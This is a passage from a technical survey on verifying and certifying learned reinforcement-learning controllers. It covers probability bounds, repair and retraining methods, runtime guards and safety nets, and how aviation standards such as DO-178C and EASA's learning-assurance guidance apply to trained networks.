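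The highest probability of an action is calculated from its own highest score and the lowest scores of the other actions. The formula printed in the paper uses 1 minus those lowest scores. This must be a misprint, because the result could be below the true probability, and an implementation would need to correct it. As with the steering scores earlier, bounds on the margins would give narrower ranges.

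### A worked example

Suppose one car follows another, and the analysis has three abstract states: long gap, short gap and crash. At each step, the policy either brakes or accelerates. Braking always leads to a long gap. Accelerating turns a long gap into a short one, and a short gap into a crash. The probability of accelerating is between 0.1 and 0.2 at a long gap and between 0.01 and 0.05 at a short gap.

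Let Aₖ be the bound on the probability of a crash within k steps from a long gap, and Bₖ the same from a short gap. Both are zero for k = 0. The worst case always uses the highest probability of accelerating, so

Aₖ = 0.2Bₖ₋₁ + 0.8Aₖ₋₁ and Bₖ = 0.05 + 0.95Aₖ₋₁.

| Steps | From a long gap | From a short gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 5.95% |

A car that starts with a long gap therefore has at most a 1.8% probability of crashing within three steps. Refinement can lower this bound. Suppose the tool splits the short-gap state and finds that a car coming from a long gap always lands in a half where the probability of accelerating is at most 0.02. The bound then falls to 0.72%.

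Using the lowest probabilities instead gives 0.19%, but in general this kind of calculation does not give a lower bound on the true probability. An abstract state counts as a failure if any state in it is a failure, so the analysis may include crashes that never happen.

### How tight the bounds are

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three tasks. To save time, the tool can replace a new abstract state with an earlier one that contains it, which makes the model smaller but the bounds looser. The table lists some of the results.

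| Task | Steps | Shape | φ | Reuses earlier states | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Boxes | 0.1 | Yes | 63% | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Boxes | 0.1 | No | 0.6% | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0% | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Boxes | 0.5 | Yes | 62% | 29 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 12% | 30 min |
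| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 3.1% | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | Boxes | 0.5 | Yes | 5.7% | 71 min |

The first three rows describe the same task with the same starting states, so they show how strongly the bound depends on the analysis. With octagons, the tool proved that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps. With boxes, it could only show that the probability of failure was at most 63%, so a high bound is not evidence that a controller is dangerous.

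A low bound can also mislead if the horizon is short. In this version of the cruise control task, the gap starts between 3 and 10 metres and the rear car's speed starts between 26 and 32 metres per second. As in the earlier version, the front car drives at 28 metres per second and the rear car can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. From the worst start, the rear car is 3 metres behind and closing at 4 metres per second, so it crashes after about 0.84 seconds even if it brakes the whole time. The 3.1% bound can be correct only if the seven steps end before then. Unless the paper misstates the starting conditions, some of the starts it covers lead to an unavoidable crash shortly after the analysis stops.

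### Training a policy that is easier to bound

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, change how they train the network so that they don't need to bound it. They divide the state space into a finite number of cells and train the network to choose actions for cells instead of exact states. Every state in a cell then has the same action probabilities, which the verifier can find by running the network once per cell. In the car example, this would replace the range of 0.1 to 0.2 with a single number for each cell.

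They then build a Markov decision process from these cells and compute upper bounds on the probability of failure. They keep the model small by reusing abstract states that fit the cells. Yang and colleagues report tighter bounds over longer horizons than the best earlier method, with less computation.

The approach can't verify an existing network without retraining it, and the proof applies only if the machine uses the same cells in operation. The policy also can't respond to differences within a cell, so large cells may hurt its performance. Smaller cells increase the number to analyze. Dividing each of six inputs into ten parts gives a million cells, although the analysis needs only those the system can reach. Some uncertainty about the plant also remains, since different states in one cell can lead to different cells at the next step.

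### Proved bounds and statistical estimates

The bound from an interval Markov decision process is a mathematical result about the model. If the bound is 3.1%, no permitted starting state has a higher probability of failure within the stated number of steps. The bound has no confidence level, and it can be wrong only if the model does not match the real system or the software has a bug.

A statistical estimate can also be wrong by chance. If 3,000 independent simulated runs all succeed, an engineer can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below 0.1%. The 95% refers to the reliability of the test, since a controller with a failure probability of exactly 0.1% would still pass all 3,000 runs about 5% of the time. The estimate also applies only to starting states drawn the same way as in the simulation, while the proved bound covers the worst starting state.

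ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe also give statistical results, and their two percentages are easy to confuse. The 99.5% is the minimum share of a box on which the property should hold, and the 99.9% is the confidence in that claim. Neither is the probability that the machine operates safely, since the remaining 0.5% of a box may be exactly where the controller spends its time.

A proved bound and an estimate from simulation are useful together. If 3% of simulated runs fail and the bound is 3.1%, a more precise analysis would add little. If no simulated run fails and the bound is 60%, either the abstraction is too coarse or the simulation is missing the worst starting states. Splitting the abstract states further and simulating from the starting states with the highest bounds can show which is the cause.

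Very small probabilities are difficult for both approaches. An engineer would need three billion runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one run in a billion. This is roughly the level required in aviation, per flight hour, for the worst failures. A proved bound doesn't require these runs, but Bacci and Parker's results cover at most 20 steps. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long runs among the field's open problems.

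## What to do when a check fails

A check can fail even when the controller is not at fault. The verifier's bounds may be too loose, the input region may contain states that never occur, or the property may forbid acceptable behaviour. Retraining usually does not help in these cases, so the engineer should find the cause first.

### Finding the cause

| Cause | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
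| Real fault | The deployed network clearly fails on the counterexample, and the state can occur | The controller |
| Loose bounds | There is no counterexample, and the computed range shrinks with more splitting | The analysis |
| Impossible input | The network fails, but the readings contradict each other or no run leads to them | The input region |
| Badly written property | A specialist finds the behaviour acceptable, or the network "fails" almost everywhere | The property |

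If the verdict is "violated", the engineer can run the deployed software on the counterexample. If the failure disappears or is smaller than the rounding error, it probably comes from a difference in arithmetic between the verifier and the deployed software. Otherwise, the engineer has to establish whether the state can occur. For a closed-loop property, a simulation from the counterexample's starting state shows this. For a single decision, the engineer can compare the counterexample's readings with the laws of physics and with recorded data.

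If the verdict is "undecided", more splitting may either rule out the forbidden outputs or narrow down where a real failure occurs. It can still be hard to tell whether the failure is real. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that steers a simulated car around two obstacles. The car had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the computed set of states overlapped the unsafe set after three steps. Either the simulation had missed a rare collision or the computed sets were too large, and the collision-free runs are not enough to tell which.

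Sometimes a good controller fails a check because the property is too strict. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) wanted to prove that a spacecraft always reaches the one it has to dock with. They could not require the distance between the two to always shrink, because a spacecraft that is drifting away has to slow down before it can approach. They instead used a weaker property, which requires that either the distance or the speed has fallen after some number of steps k.

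In a closed loop, the engineer also has to find out when the controller went wrong. Suppose a car is closing on the one in front at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to match the other car's speed. If the gap is only 8 metres, no action can prevent a crash, so the controller made its mistake earlier. Kresse and colleagues call the set of such states the *losing set*. Correcting only the last action before a crash therefore often fails to prevent it.

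Once the engineer has confirmed that a fault is real, they can choose from the remedies below, which range from retraining the whole controller to leaving it unchanged and guarding it.

### Retraining with the verifier in the loop

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, made verification part of training. As in the cell-based training described earlier, the network chooses one action for each box of states, because it reads the limits of the current box instead of the exact state. Each round has four steps:

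1. Train the network on the current boxes.
2. For each box, use the plant's equations to compute a range that contains every possible next state, and link the box to all boxes that overlap this range.
3. Check the properties on the resulting graph.
4. If a property fails, split the boxes where it fails and return to step 1.

Trainify splits a box only along the variables that the property mentions, which limits the number of new boxes. Some counterexamples are false alarms, because the graph can contain links that no real run follows. Jin and colleagues split the boxes in these false alarms too, because they can't easily tell which counterexamples are real. This adds extra rounds of training.

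Step 2 must not miss any next state. In the paper's worked example, a car starts with a velocity between 0 and 0.02. The paper gives the next velocity as −0.0035 to 0.0165, but its formula gives −0.0015 to 0.0189. A graph built from the printed range would leave out some velocities the car can reach, so a proof based on it could be wrong.

On six control tasks, Trainify proved all 16 combinations of network and property that Jin and colleagues tested. For conventionally trained networks, the reachability tool Verisig 2.0 proved only eight. This comparison overstates Trainify's advantage, because Verisig could not handle the property in six of the other eight cases. However, simulations found real violations in three of those eight cases.

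Network size hardly affects how long Trainify's checks take. For one property of the MountainCar task, its average check took 27 seconds with 16 neurons per layer and 29 seconds with 200, while Verisig's time rose from 46 to 3,709 seconds. Trainify's hardest task was cart-pole, where each round took about two minutes of training and 54 minutes of checking. The method also requires a deterministic plant with known equations.

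Counterexamples can also show the developer what to redesign. Mandal and colleagues began with a docking controller that had two layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow, and in many regions they found counterexamples for every k they tried. In one of them, the spacecraft started less than a metre from its target, moved steadily away, and turned back only after many steps. They made four changes:

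- They cut each layer to 20 neurons and replaced tanh with ReLU.
- They removed two inputs, the current speed and the speed limit, which seemed to encourage irregular paths.
- They rewarded the network for reducing the same measure of distance that the property uses, the sum |x| + |y|.
- They started training runs within 5 metres of the target instead of 150, and trained with a smaller docking zone.

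The retrained spacecraft flew almost straight to its target. Mandal and colleagues divided the state space into 25 regions and split those whose checks timed out, which produced 71 regions. They proved the property for all of them, with k between 1 and 12. The average proof took 194 seconds and the longest took 72 minutes.

The property implies that the spacecraft starts moving towards its target at some point, because its speed cannot fall for ever, but it does not imply that the spacecraft docks. The paper leaves proving that it then keeps getting closer for later work. The stated region also includes the target itself, where the property is false for any controller because a spacecraft at rest there cannot reduce its distance or its speed. The proofs must therefore leave out some area around the target that the paper does not mention.

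Mandal and colleagues got their most complete results from a second approach. They trained the controller together with a function that combines the barrier and Lyapunov conditions, and retrained both on counterexamples until the verifier found none. They report that this guarantees both docking and compliance with the speed limit.

Kresse and colleagues point out that retraining changes the policy everywhere, so fixing one failure can introduce another. The engineer has to check every property again after each round of retraining.

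### Training against the worst case

A developer can train the network on the verifier's bounds instead of waiting for counterexamples. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduces CAROL, a method that does this for sensor errors. In each round, CAROL learns a model of the plant from experience, then uses abstract interpretation to compute the lowest total reward that any sensor error of at most ε could cause. Training penalises the gap between this worst case and the normal reward.

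In a two-step example from the paper, the state s starts at 1 and the policy sets the action a equal to the sensor reading. The reward at each step is s + a, and the next state is also s + a on average. Without sensor errors, the rewards are 2 and 4, for a total of 6. If each reading can be off by up to 0.5, the first action lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the first reward and the next state both lie in [1.5, 2.5]. The second reading then lies in [1, 3] and the second reward in [2.5, 5.5]. The total is therefore at least 4, so sensor errors can reduce the total reward by at most 2.

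CAROL's certificate is a lower bound on expected reward over a fixed number of steps. It averages over starting states and the plant's randomness, and takes the worst case only over the sensor errors. Collisions affect it only through the reward, so a policy that crashes on rare occasions could still have a good certificate.

The guarantee is probabilistic because CAROL learns the plant model and samples the runs. If R̂ is the computed bound, the true reward R under the worst sensor errors satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

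R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(Nδ)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ)C.

The first correction accounts for sampling, where N is the number of runs and Var is the variance of their bounds. With the experiments' 25 starting states and 95% confidence, it is about 0.9 standard deviations. The second accounts for errors in the learned model, where δ_E is the chance that a prediction is off by more than the allowed error, T is the number of steps and C is a constant. The experiments set δ_E to 0.1, which makes this correction 65% of C after ten steps. The certified scores in the paper are values of R̂ before either correction.

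The certificates also cover only short runs and small errors. The developers trained the policies against sensor errors of up to 0.05 or 0.075 but certified them only for errors of 1/255. Even so, CAROL could not give a good bound over 10 steps for Ant, a walking robot, or over 20 steps for HalfCheetah, a running robot. Full episodes of these tasks can last 1,000 steps.

CAROL's training itself made the robots more resistant to attack. Simulated attacks on the sensors cut Ant's reward from 4,052 to 406 with the standard algorithm that CAROL builds on, but only from 5,697 to 5,362 with CAROL. For HalfCheetah, CAROL raised the reward under attack from 2,315 to 3,962 but lowered the reward in normal conditions from 7,706 to 5,822.

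### Replacing the network with linear pieces

If the network's complexity causes the loose bounds, the developer can train a simpler policy. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, divide the state space into regions and give each region a linear rule, a = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. During training, a network produces each region's coefficients. Afterwards the developer extracts them, and an ordinary reachability tool can analyse the rules together with the plant without approximating the network.

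One region with a linear rule can replace many regions with constant actions. Tian and colleagues compared how many regions each design needed to reach the same reward. Cart-pole needed 16 regions with linear rules and 254 with constant actions. A quadrotor with twelve state variables needed one region with a linear rule and 412 with constant actions.

The tool LinCon verified all 26 test cases, while the reachability tools Polar and Verisig 2.0 verified 20 and nine ordinary networks on the same tasks. LinCon was up to 439 times as fast as Verisig, or up to 58 times as fast when Verisig used 20 processor cores. For the quadrotor, LinCon computed 15 steps in about 18 minutes, while the other two tools had completed two steps after two hours. Training took 6% longer than for ordinary networks on cart-pole and 11% longer on the quadrotor.

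The quadrotor policy now has a single region, so each command is one linear formula. Engineers have designed controllers of this kind without neural networks for decades. The speed-up therefore comes from verifying a much simpler controller. A linear rule is a good choice if it achieves the required reward, but the result does not help with a task that needs a complicated policy.

When a policy has several regions, its command can jump at the border between them. The paper lists the four rules for one small task, and these rules give commands between −0.30 and −0.17 at the point where the regions meet. Tian and colleagues found that the policies handled sensor noise about as well as ordinary networks did.

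### Repairing only the failing cells

A repair keeps the trained controller and changes its action only where the proof requires it. ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, works on controllers that, like Trainify's, choose one action for each cell of the state space. It proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the reachable states step by step until some cell's action leads to an unsafe state or into the known part of the losing set.
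2. Search for other actions in that cell that allow the run to continue safely.
3. If there are none, go back one step and search again, now requiring one more safe step.
4. Choose one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements found so far, staying close to the original controller.
5. Recompute the reachable states from the earliest step affected, and continue.

Step 3 handles the case where the car is already going too fast to brake in time. Step 4 is necessary because two separate repairs may require different actions in the same cell. Any repaired controller the method returns has passed the full closed-loop check. The search always ends, but it may not find a repair, either because none exists or because the sets are too loose to show that one works.

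ReachECO keeps the action in every other cell bit-for-bit identical. Whole runs can still differ, because a changed action can lead the machine to different states. The changes may also improve performance. In a cruise control task, the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

The table compares methods on that task, in which a car must avoid hitting a second car that drives at constant speed up to 100 metres ahead. Some methods need the losing set in advance. REASSURE adds a small patch network for each failing region, and STLGym continues training with a reward based on the safety property.

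| Method | Given the losing set | Proved safe | Time | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
| ReachECO, with full braking as the only alternative action | No | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Retraining the same controllers on their failures | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Retraining ordinary networks on their failures | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| REASSURE | Yes | Not checked | 88 s | 1% |
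| STLGym | No | No | 47 s | 41% |

REASSURE changed the least, but it started from a safer network, and the verifier could not handle the patched network. ReachECO's proofs hold for any length of time because the computed sets stopped growing.

In a docking task like that of Mandal and colleagues, ReachECO proved three controllers safe for the more than 850 steps they took to dock. One had failed in about a quarter of simulated runs before its repair, which changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Another needed no change. The whole process took 15 to 65 minutes per controller. For the car that had no collisions in 1,000 runs, ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. Some of those changes may fix faults that do not exist, but this is a minor drawback if the alternative is a long search for tighter bounds.

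The method does not work on an ordinary network, so the developer has to train a controller with cells from the start. Kresse and colleagues use a special kind that turns into a digital circuit. Searching many steps back is also slow. With a 30-metre range, the cruise control search took 163 seconds when ReachECO did not record losing states as it found them, and 29 seconds when it did.

### Guarding the controller at run time

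*Runtime assurance* limits what the network can do without changing the network itself. It has three parts: a *monitor* that checks each proposed action, a *backup* controller that the engineer trusts, and a *switching rule* that decides whether the network or the backup controls the machine. A *shield* is similar, but it replaces individual unsafe actions with safe ones.

The switching rule needs a set R of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the machine safe. R must be an invariant under the backup and contain no unsafe state. The monitor accepts the network's action only if every possible next state lies in R and the machine passes through no unsafe state on the way. Otherwise the backup takes over. A machine that starts in R therefore stays in R, whatever action the network proposes.

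The monitor has to look ahead because one more action from the network can make recovery impossible. For example, the car closing at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to brake. If the gap is 12 metres, a rule that compares only these two distances lets the network continue. If the network then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second, the gap shrinks to 6.75 metres and the closing speed rises to 11 metres per second. The backup now needs 12.1 metres to brake, so a crash is certain. To allow that acceleration safely, the monitor must require a gap of at least 17.35 metres, plus an allowance for sensor error and delay.

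A monitor can also use results from offline verification, such as ProVe's list of the boxes on which a property fails. ProVe's developers measured less than 0.01 seconds per lookup for a robot arm, but about 1.02 seconds at a violation rate of 12%, which is too slow for a machine that makes several decisions per second. A search tree like the one Trainify uses to find boxes would probably speed this up. The list must include the undecided boxes too. Because it shows only that an action breaks the property, the engineer still has to provide a safe alternative.

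*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses verification to divide the inputs into regions proved safe and regions that may be unsafe, and runs a shield only in the regions that may be unsafe. The paper reports that this greatly reduces overhead and keeps the same guarantee.

### Safety nets

A *safety net* stores the correct answers for the inputs on which a network is wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026) on VCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HCAS, which are simplified open-source systems. As with ACAS Xu, the networks imitate a table of correct advisories, here on a grid of states. The team ran the networks on every grid point and, wherever a network disagreed with the table, stored the point with its correct advisory. In operation, a check module rounds the current state to the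 nearest grid point and looks it up in the store. The system uses the stored advisory if there is one and the network's otherwise.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per decision on a desktop processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

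The combined system always agrees with the table at the grid points, however poor the network is. Between grid points, its output depends on how the inputs are rounded. HCAS has 41 values for each angle, so if they are evenly spaced, the system treats a heading up to 4.5 degrees from a grid value as that value. An earlier version of the idea, which Christensen and colleagues summarise, verified the network on whole boxes instead of points. Its guarantee therefore had no gaps between points, but it covered only fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

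Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of their safety nets with the 4 GiB that a full collision avoidance table needs, but that table covers far more states than HCAS or VCAS. Their system already rounds states to the grid, so it could store the best advisory for every grid point. At one byte each, this would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety net in each case. They propose a more compact way to store the corrections, which would cut the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. The results therefore show how a safety net works, but give little evidence that it saves memory. The method also requires a correct answer for every grid point, which few reinforcement learning tasks have.

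### Does a guard only move the problem?

With a guard, the safety proof must cover the monitor and backup instead of the network. If the monitor classifies a state as recoverable when the backup cannot recover from it, the machine is no safer than before. The monitor and backup also depend on the plant model, and a faulty sensor can feed wrong data to the monitor and the network at the same time.

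The usual reply is that the monitor and backup can be simple. For the car, the monitor is a formula for braking distance and the backup applies the brakes. Engineers can verify both with established methods, and the proof still holds after the developer retrains the network. A guard also protects against failures that the offline checks missed.

Relying on a backup controller is convincing for machines that have an easy way to stay safe, such as a car that can stop. It is less convincing for a walking robot in mid-stride or an aircraft that cannot pause in the air, because the backup is itself difficult to design. Finding the states from which the backup can recover is also hard in general. Kresse and colleagues note that for sufficiently general systems, no algorithm can always compute the losing set (the states from which safety can't be guaranteed) exactly. An engineer can use a smaller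 set of states known to be recoverable, but the backup then takes over more often. If it is in control most of the time, there is little point in having the learned controller.

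## What certification standards demand

A controller that has passed every check still needs approval before it can control an aircraft in service. The manufacturer has to show that it developed the controller carefully enough for the harm a failure could cause, and safety standards define how much care is required. Aviation's standards are among the most detailed, but they were designed for software that people write from explicit requirements, so some of their demands fit a trained network badly.

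### From hazard to assurance level

Aircraft developers follow ARP4754B, a guideline on developing aircraft systems from the standards body SAE International, and its companion on safety assessment, ARP4761A. Regulators accept both series of guidelines as a way to comply with their system safety rules, according to a glossary by the aviation news site The Air Current.

The work starts with what the aircraft has to do, regardless of the technology. A *functional hazard assessment* lists each function and the consequences if it stops or goes wrong. For automatic braking after landing, the list would include no braking, braking on one side only, and braking before touchdown. Safety engineers give each failure a severity class. The class determines how rare the failure must be and which *development assurance level* applies, meaning how much rigour the development needs. For large aeroplanes,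 the classes are:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to fly reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D |
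| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

Engineers then write requirements for the aircraft, its systems, and the individual items of hardware and software. For example, if the aircraft must stop within a certain distance on a wet runway, the braking system must reach a certain deceleration, and the braking software must send its first command within a set number of milliseconds of touchdown. *Traceability* means that a reviewer can follow the links from the aircraft's requirements down to the hardware and software, and back up. Missing links reveal requirements that nobody has implemented and software that does something nobody asked for. *Independent verification* means that someone other than the author checks the work. Higher levels require independent checks on more of the work.

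Under ARP4754B, if two independent parts both have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, the developer can build one to level A and the other to a level as low as C. A level A guard might therefore allow a level C network, provided that no single error can affect both. It is unclear whether the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would accept this for learned components. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA does not allow a lower level simply because the network is one component of a larger system. They do not discuss independent guards.

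### How DO-178C works

DO-178C is the standard for airborne software. The US standards body RTCA publishes it, and Europe uses the same text under the name ED-12C. The software's assurance level determines how many of the standard's objectives apply.

| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
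| B | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

At levels A to C, the developer writes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. The developer traces each stage to the one before it. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, and *structural coverage* measures how much of the code those tests run. If no test runs a piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

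For the line `if (on_ground && speed > 20) brake();`, a single test in which the aircraft brakes runs every statement. Covering the decision takes a second test, in which the aircraft does not brake. Level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, which means showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Here that takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

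### A trained network under DO-178C

A trained network easily meets some of these demands. For example, DO-178C requires an analysis of the longest time the software can take to run. Ordinary code can take different paths depending on its input, but a network performs almost the same operations every time, about 13,000 multiplications for an ACAS Xu network. Its memory use is also fixed. A network that no longer learns can be fully deterministic on suitable hardware, as The Air Current's glossary notes.

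Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can achieve 100% structural coverage of the code that runs a neural network. This code is a short loop over the weights, with a line such as `if (z < 0) z = 0;` that runs for each neuron. In a network with hundreds of neurons, almost any input makes `z` negative for some and positive for others, so one test takes both branches. The decision has only one condition, so that test also meets the level A criterion. But in an ACAS Xu network, it covers only one of up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of neuron signs. Coverage tools measure how much of the code has been tested, but a network's behaviour depends almost entirely on its weights, which the tools treat as data.

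DO-178C requires the developer to verify that any data file that influences how software behaves is correct and complete. This works for a table of runway lengths, where each entry has a right value, but not for a neural network's weights, because no requirement determines what any single weight should be.

Traceability breaks for the same reason, but only at one link in the chain. The list of layers and weights is detailed enough to code from, so it can serve as the low-level requirements, and the code traces to it without difficulty. The list does not trace upwards to the high-level requirements. Property 5 of ACAS Xu, for example, requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near on the left, but no particular group of weights implements it. Changing a single weight might affect every property that its network has to satisfy. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025),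 a presentation by the committee writing aviation's standard for machine learning, this missing link is one of the main gaps in current certification practice. (EUROCAE is the European counterpart of RTCA.)

### Proof in place of tests

RTCA published DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, with DO-178C in 2011. The supplement lets developers replace some reviews and tests with mathematical proof, on three main conditions. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the developer must justify that the method is sound, and the developer must state and justify every assumption behind the analysis.

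A network and a VNN-LIB property easily meet the first condition, but the other two take more work. For example, if the proof assumes exact arithmetic, the developer needs to bound the rounding error on the aircraft's processor. The verifier also needs approval under another standard, DO-330. Even with a proof, the developer still needs to run tests on the flight computer.

If proofs replace the tests of the low-level requirements, DO-333 replaces structural coverage with other demands, including that the requirements be complete, meaning that they specify the required output for every input condition. Most published properties, including the ten for ACAS Xu, fall far short of this. The ACAS Xu developers could use their original table of scores as a complete specification, at least at its grid points. Without such a table, a developer can prove many requirements and still be unable to show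 that the set is complete.

### One failure in a billion hours

The target for catastrophic failures comes from a calculation in the guidance for large aeroplanes. Historically, about one serious accident occurred per million flight hours, and about a tenth were caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together should cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each should occur at most once per billion flight hours.

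The target applies to failures of the aircraft's systems, such as the loss of all braking, not to software itself. Engineers calculate the probability of such a failure from the failure rates of pumps, valves and circuits. They include no rate for software errors because software does not wear out. It fails whenever an input triggers a fault, and every copy has the same fault. DO-178C therefore assigns no failure rates to its levels. Level A means the developer met 71 objectives, and there is no way to convert that into an error rate such as one per billion hours.

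Testing could not show such a rate anyway. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this probability must be at most 5%, so T must be at least ln 20/λ, or about 3/λ. For λ = 10⁻⁹, this means three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network would restart the count. For the less severe classes, the same formula gives 30 million hours at level B, 300,000 at level C and 3,000 at level D, so testing alone is realistic only for the least severe failures.

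A thousand processors, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would cover three billion hours in about four months. But the result would depend on whether the simulator reproduces rare events at the right frequency, and nobody has three billion hours of real flight data to check that.

Learned networks fit awkwardly into this scheme because many have a known error rate. The HCAS collision avoidance networks, for example, disagree with their table at 0.35% of grid points. A controller that decides once per second makes 3,600 decisions an hour. If any single wrong decision could cause a catastrophe, and errors were independent, the permitted rate would be about three wrong decisions in ten trillion. The system around the network therefore has to tolerate individual errors. The committee's presentation treats a deployed network as ordinary software that is either correct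 or not, but it also describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted errors. These views are hard to reconcile because a network with an accepted error rate is not correct in the sense DO-178C intends.

### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA has proposed *learning assurance* as a substitute for the broken link between requirements and weights. It is a set of planned activities that justify confidence in a trained model. The developer has to show that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the model meets its requirements, and that the model performs well on inputs not used in training. Development is usually drawn as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data and training, which makes a W.

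In March 2024, EASA set out detailed objectives in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is not binding, but EASA can apply it to a project through special conditions. The table lists some of the objectives as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, and what makes them harder for reinforcement learning.

| Objective | What the developer has to do | Added difficulty with reinforcement learning |
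|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define quality requirements for the data and check the data against them | The policy produces its own data in training, usually in a simulator |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test the model on independent data | Nobody has labelled the correct action in each state |
| LM-03 | Identify the training environment, and qualify it if the safety case relies on it | The environment includes the simulator and the reward |
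| LM-04 | Give numerical bounds on how well the model generalises | The policy influences which states it meets |
| LM-06 | Show that converting the trained model for the aircraft's computer does not degrade it | None |

LM-04 shows the difficulty most clearly. For a classifier with n independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most √(ln 20/(2n)). With 10,000 images, this is 1.2 percentage points. But 10,000 states from 20 control runs of 500 steps are not independent, because each state depends on the one before. The developer can count whole runs instead if each starts from a randomly drawn state, but then n is only 20 and the bound is 27 percentage points. The bound also holds only for the plant and starting conditions used in the test.

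Statistical evidence cannot meet all the objectives. Christensen and colleagues point out that EASA expects evidence of stable and robust behaviour across the whole operating range, including edge cases, which no finite set of tests can provide. Verification methods are natural candidates for providing it, and EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* explored them for several of these objectives.

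Issue 02 concentrates on supervised learning, where the training data include the correct answers, and gives reinforcement learning controllers no route to approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only supervised models trained before they enter service, and none at level A or B.

### The European proposals since 2025

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, covering supervised and unsupervised learning. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA intends to extend them to reinforcement learning later. EASA probably left reinforcement learning out because its plan for this rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the work on Issue 02.

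A learned controller may also fall outside the proposal because of its AI level. EASA (2026) distinguishes four AI levels by the role of the human user. These are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision.
- Level 1 assists a person who makes the decision, as when a system advises a pilot to turn.
- Level 2 acts automatically while a person oversees it.
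- Level 3 acts with little or no human intervention in real time.

NPA 2025-07 covers levels 1 and 2. A controller that makes many decisions per second with nobody able to step in could belong to level 3, regardless of how it was trained.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, addresses both gaps. EASA (2026) says it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and level 3. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters, Issue 03 extends learning assurance from training data to "scenarios" and knowledge bases. Scenarios probably play the role of data in reinforcement learning, since a policy learns from the situations its simulator presents. If so, developers would need to show that their scenarios are correct, complete and representative,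 as they now must for data sets.

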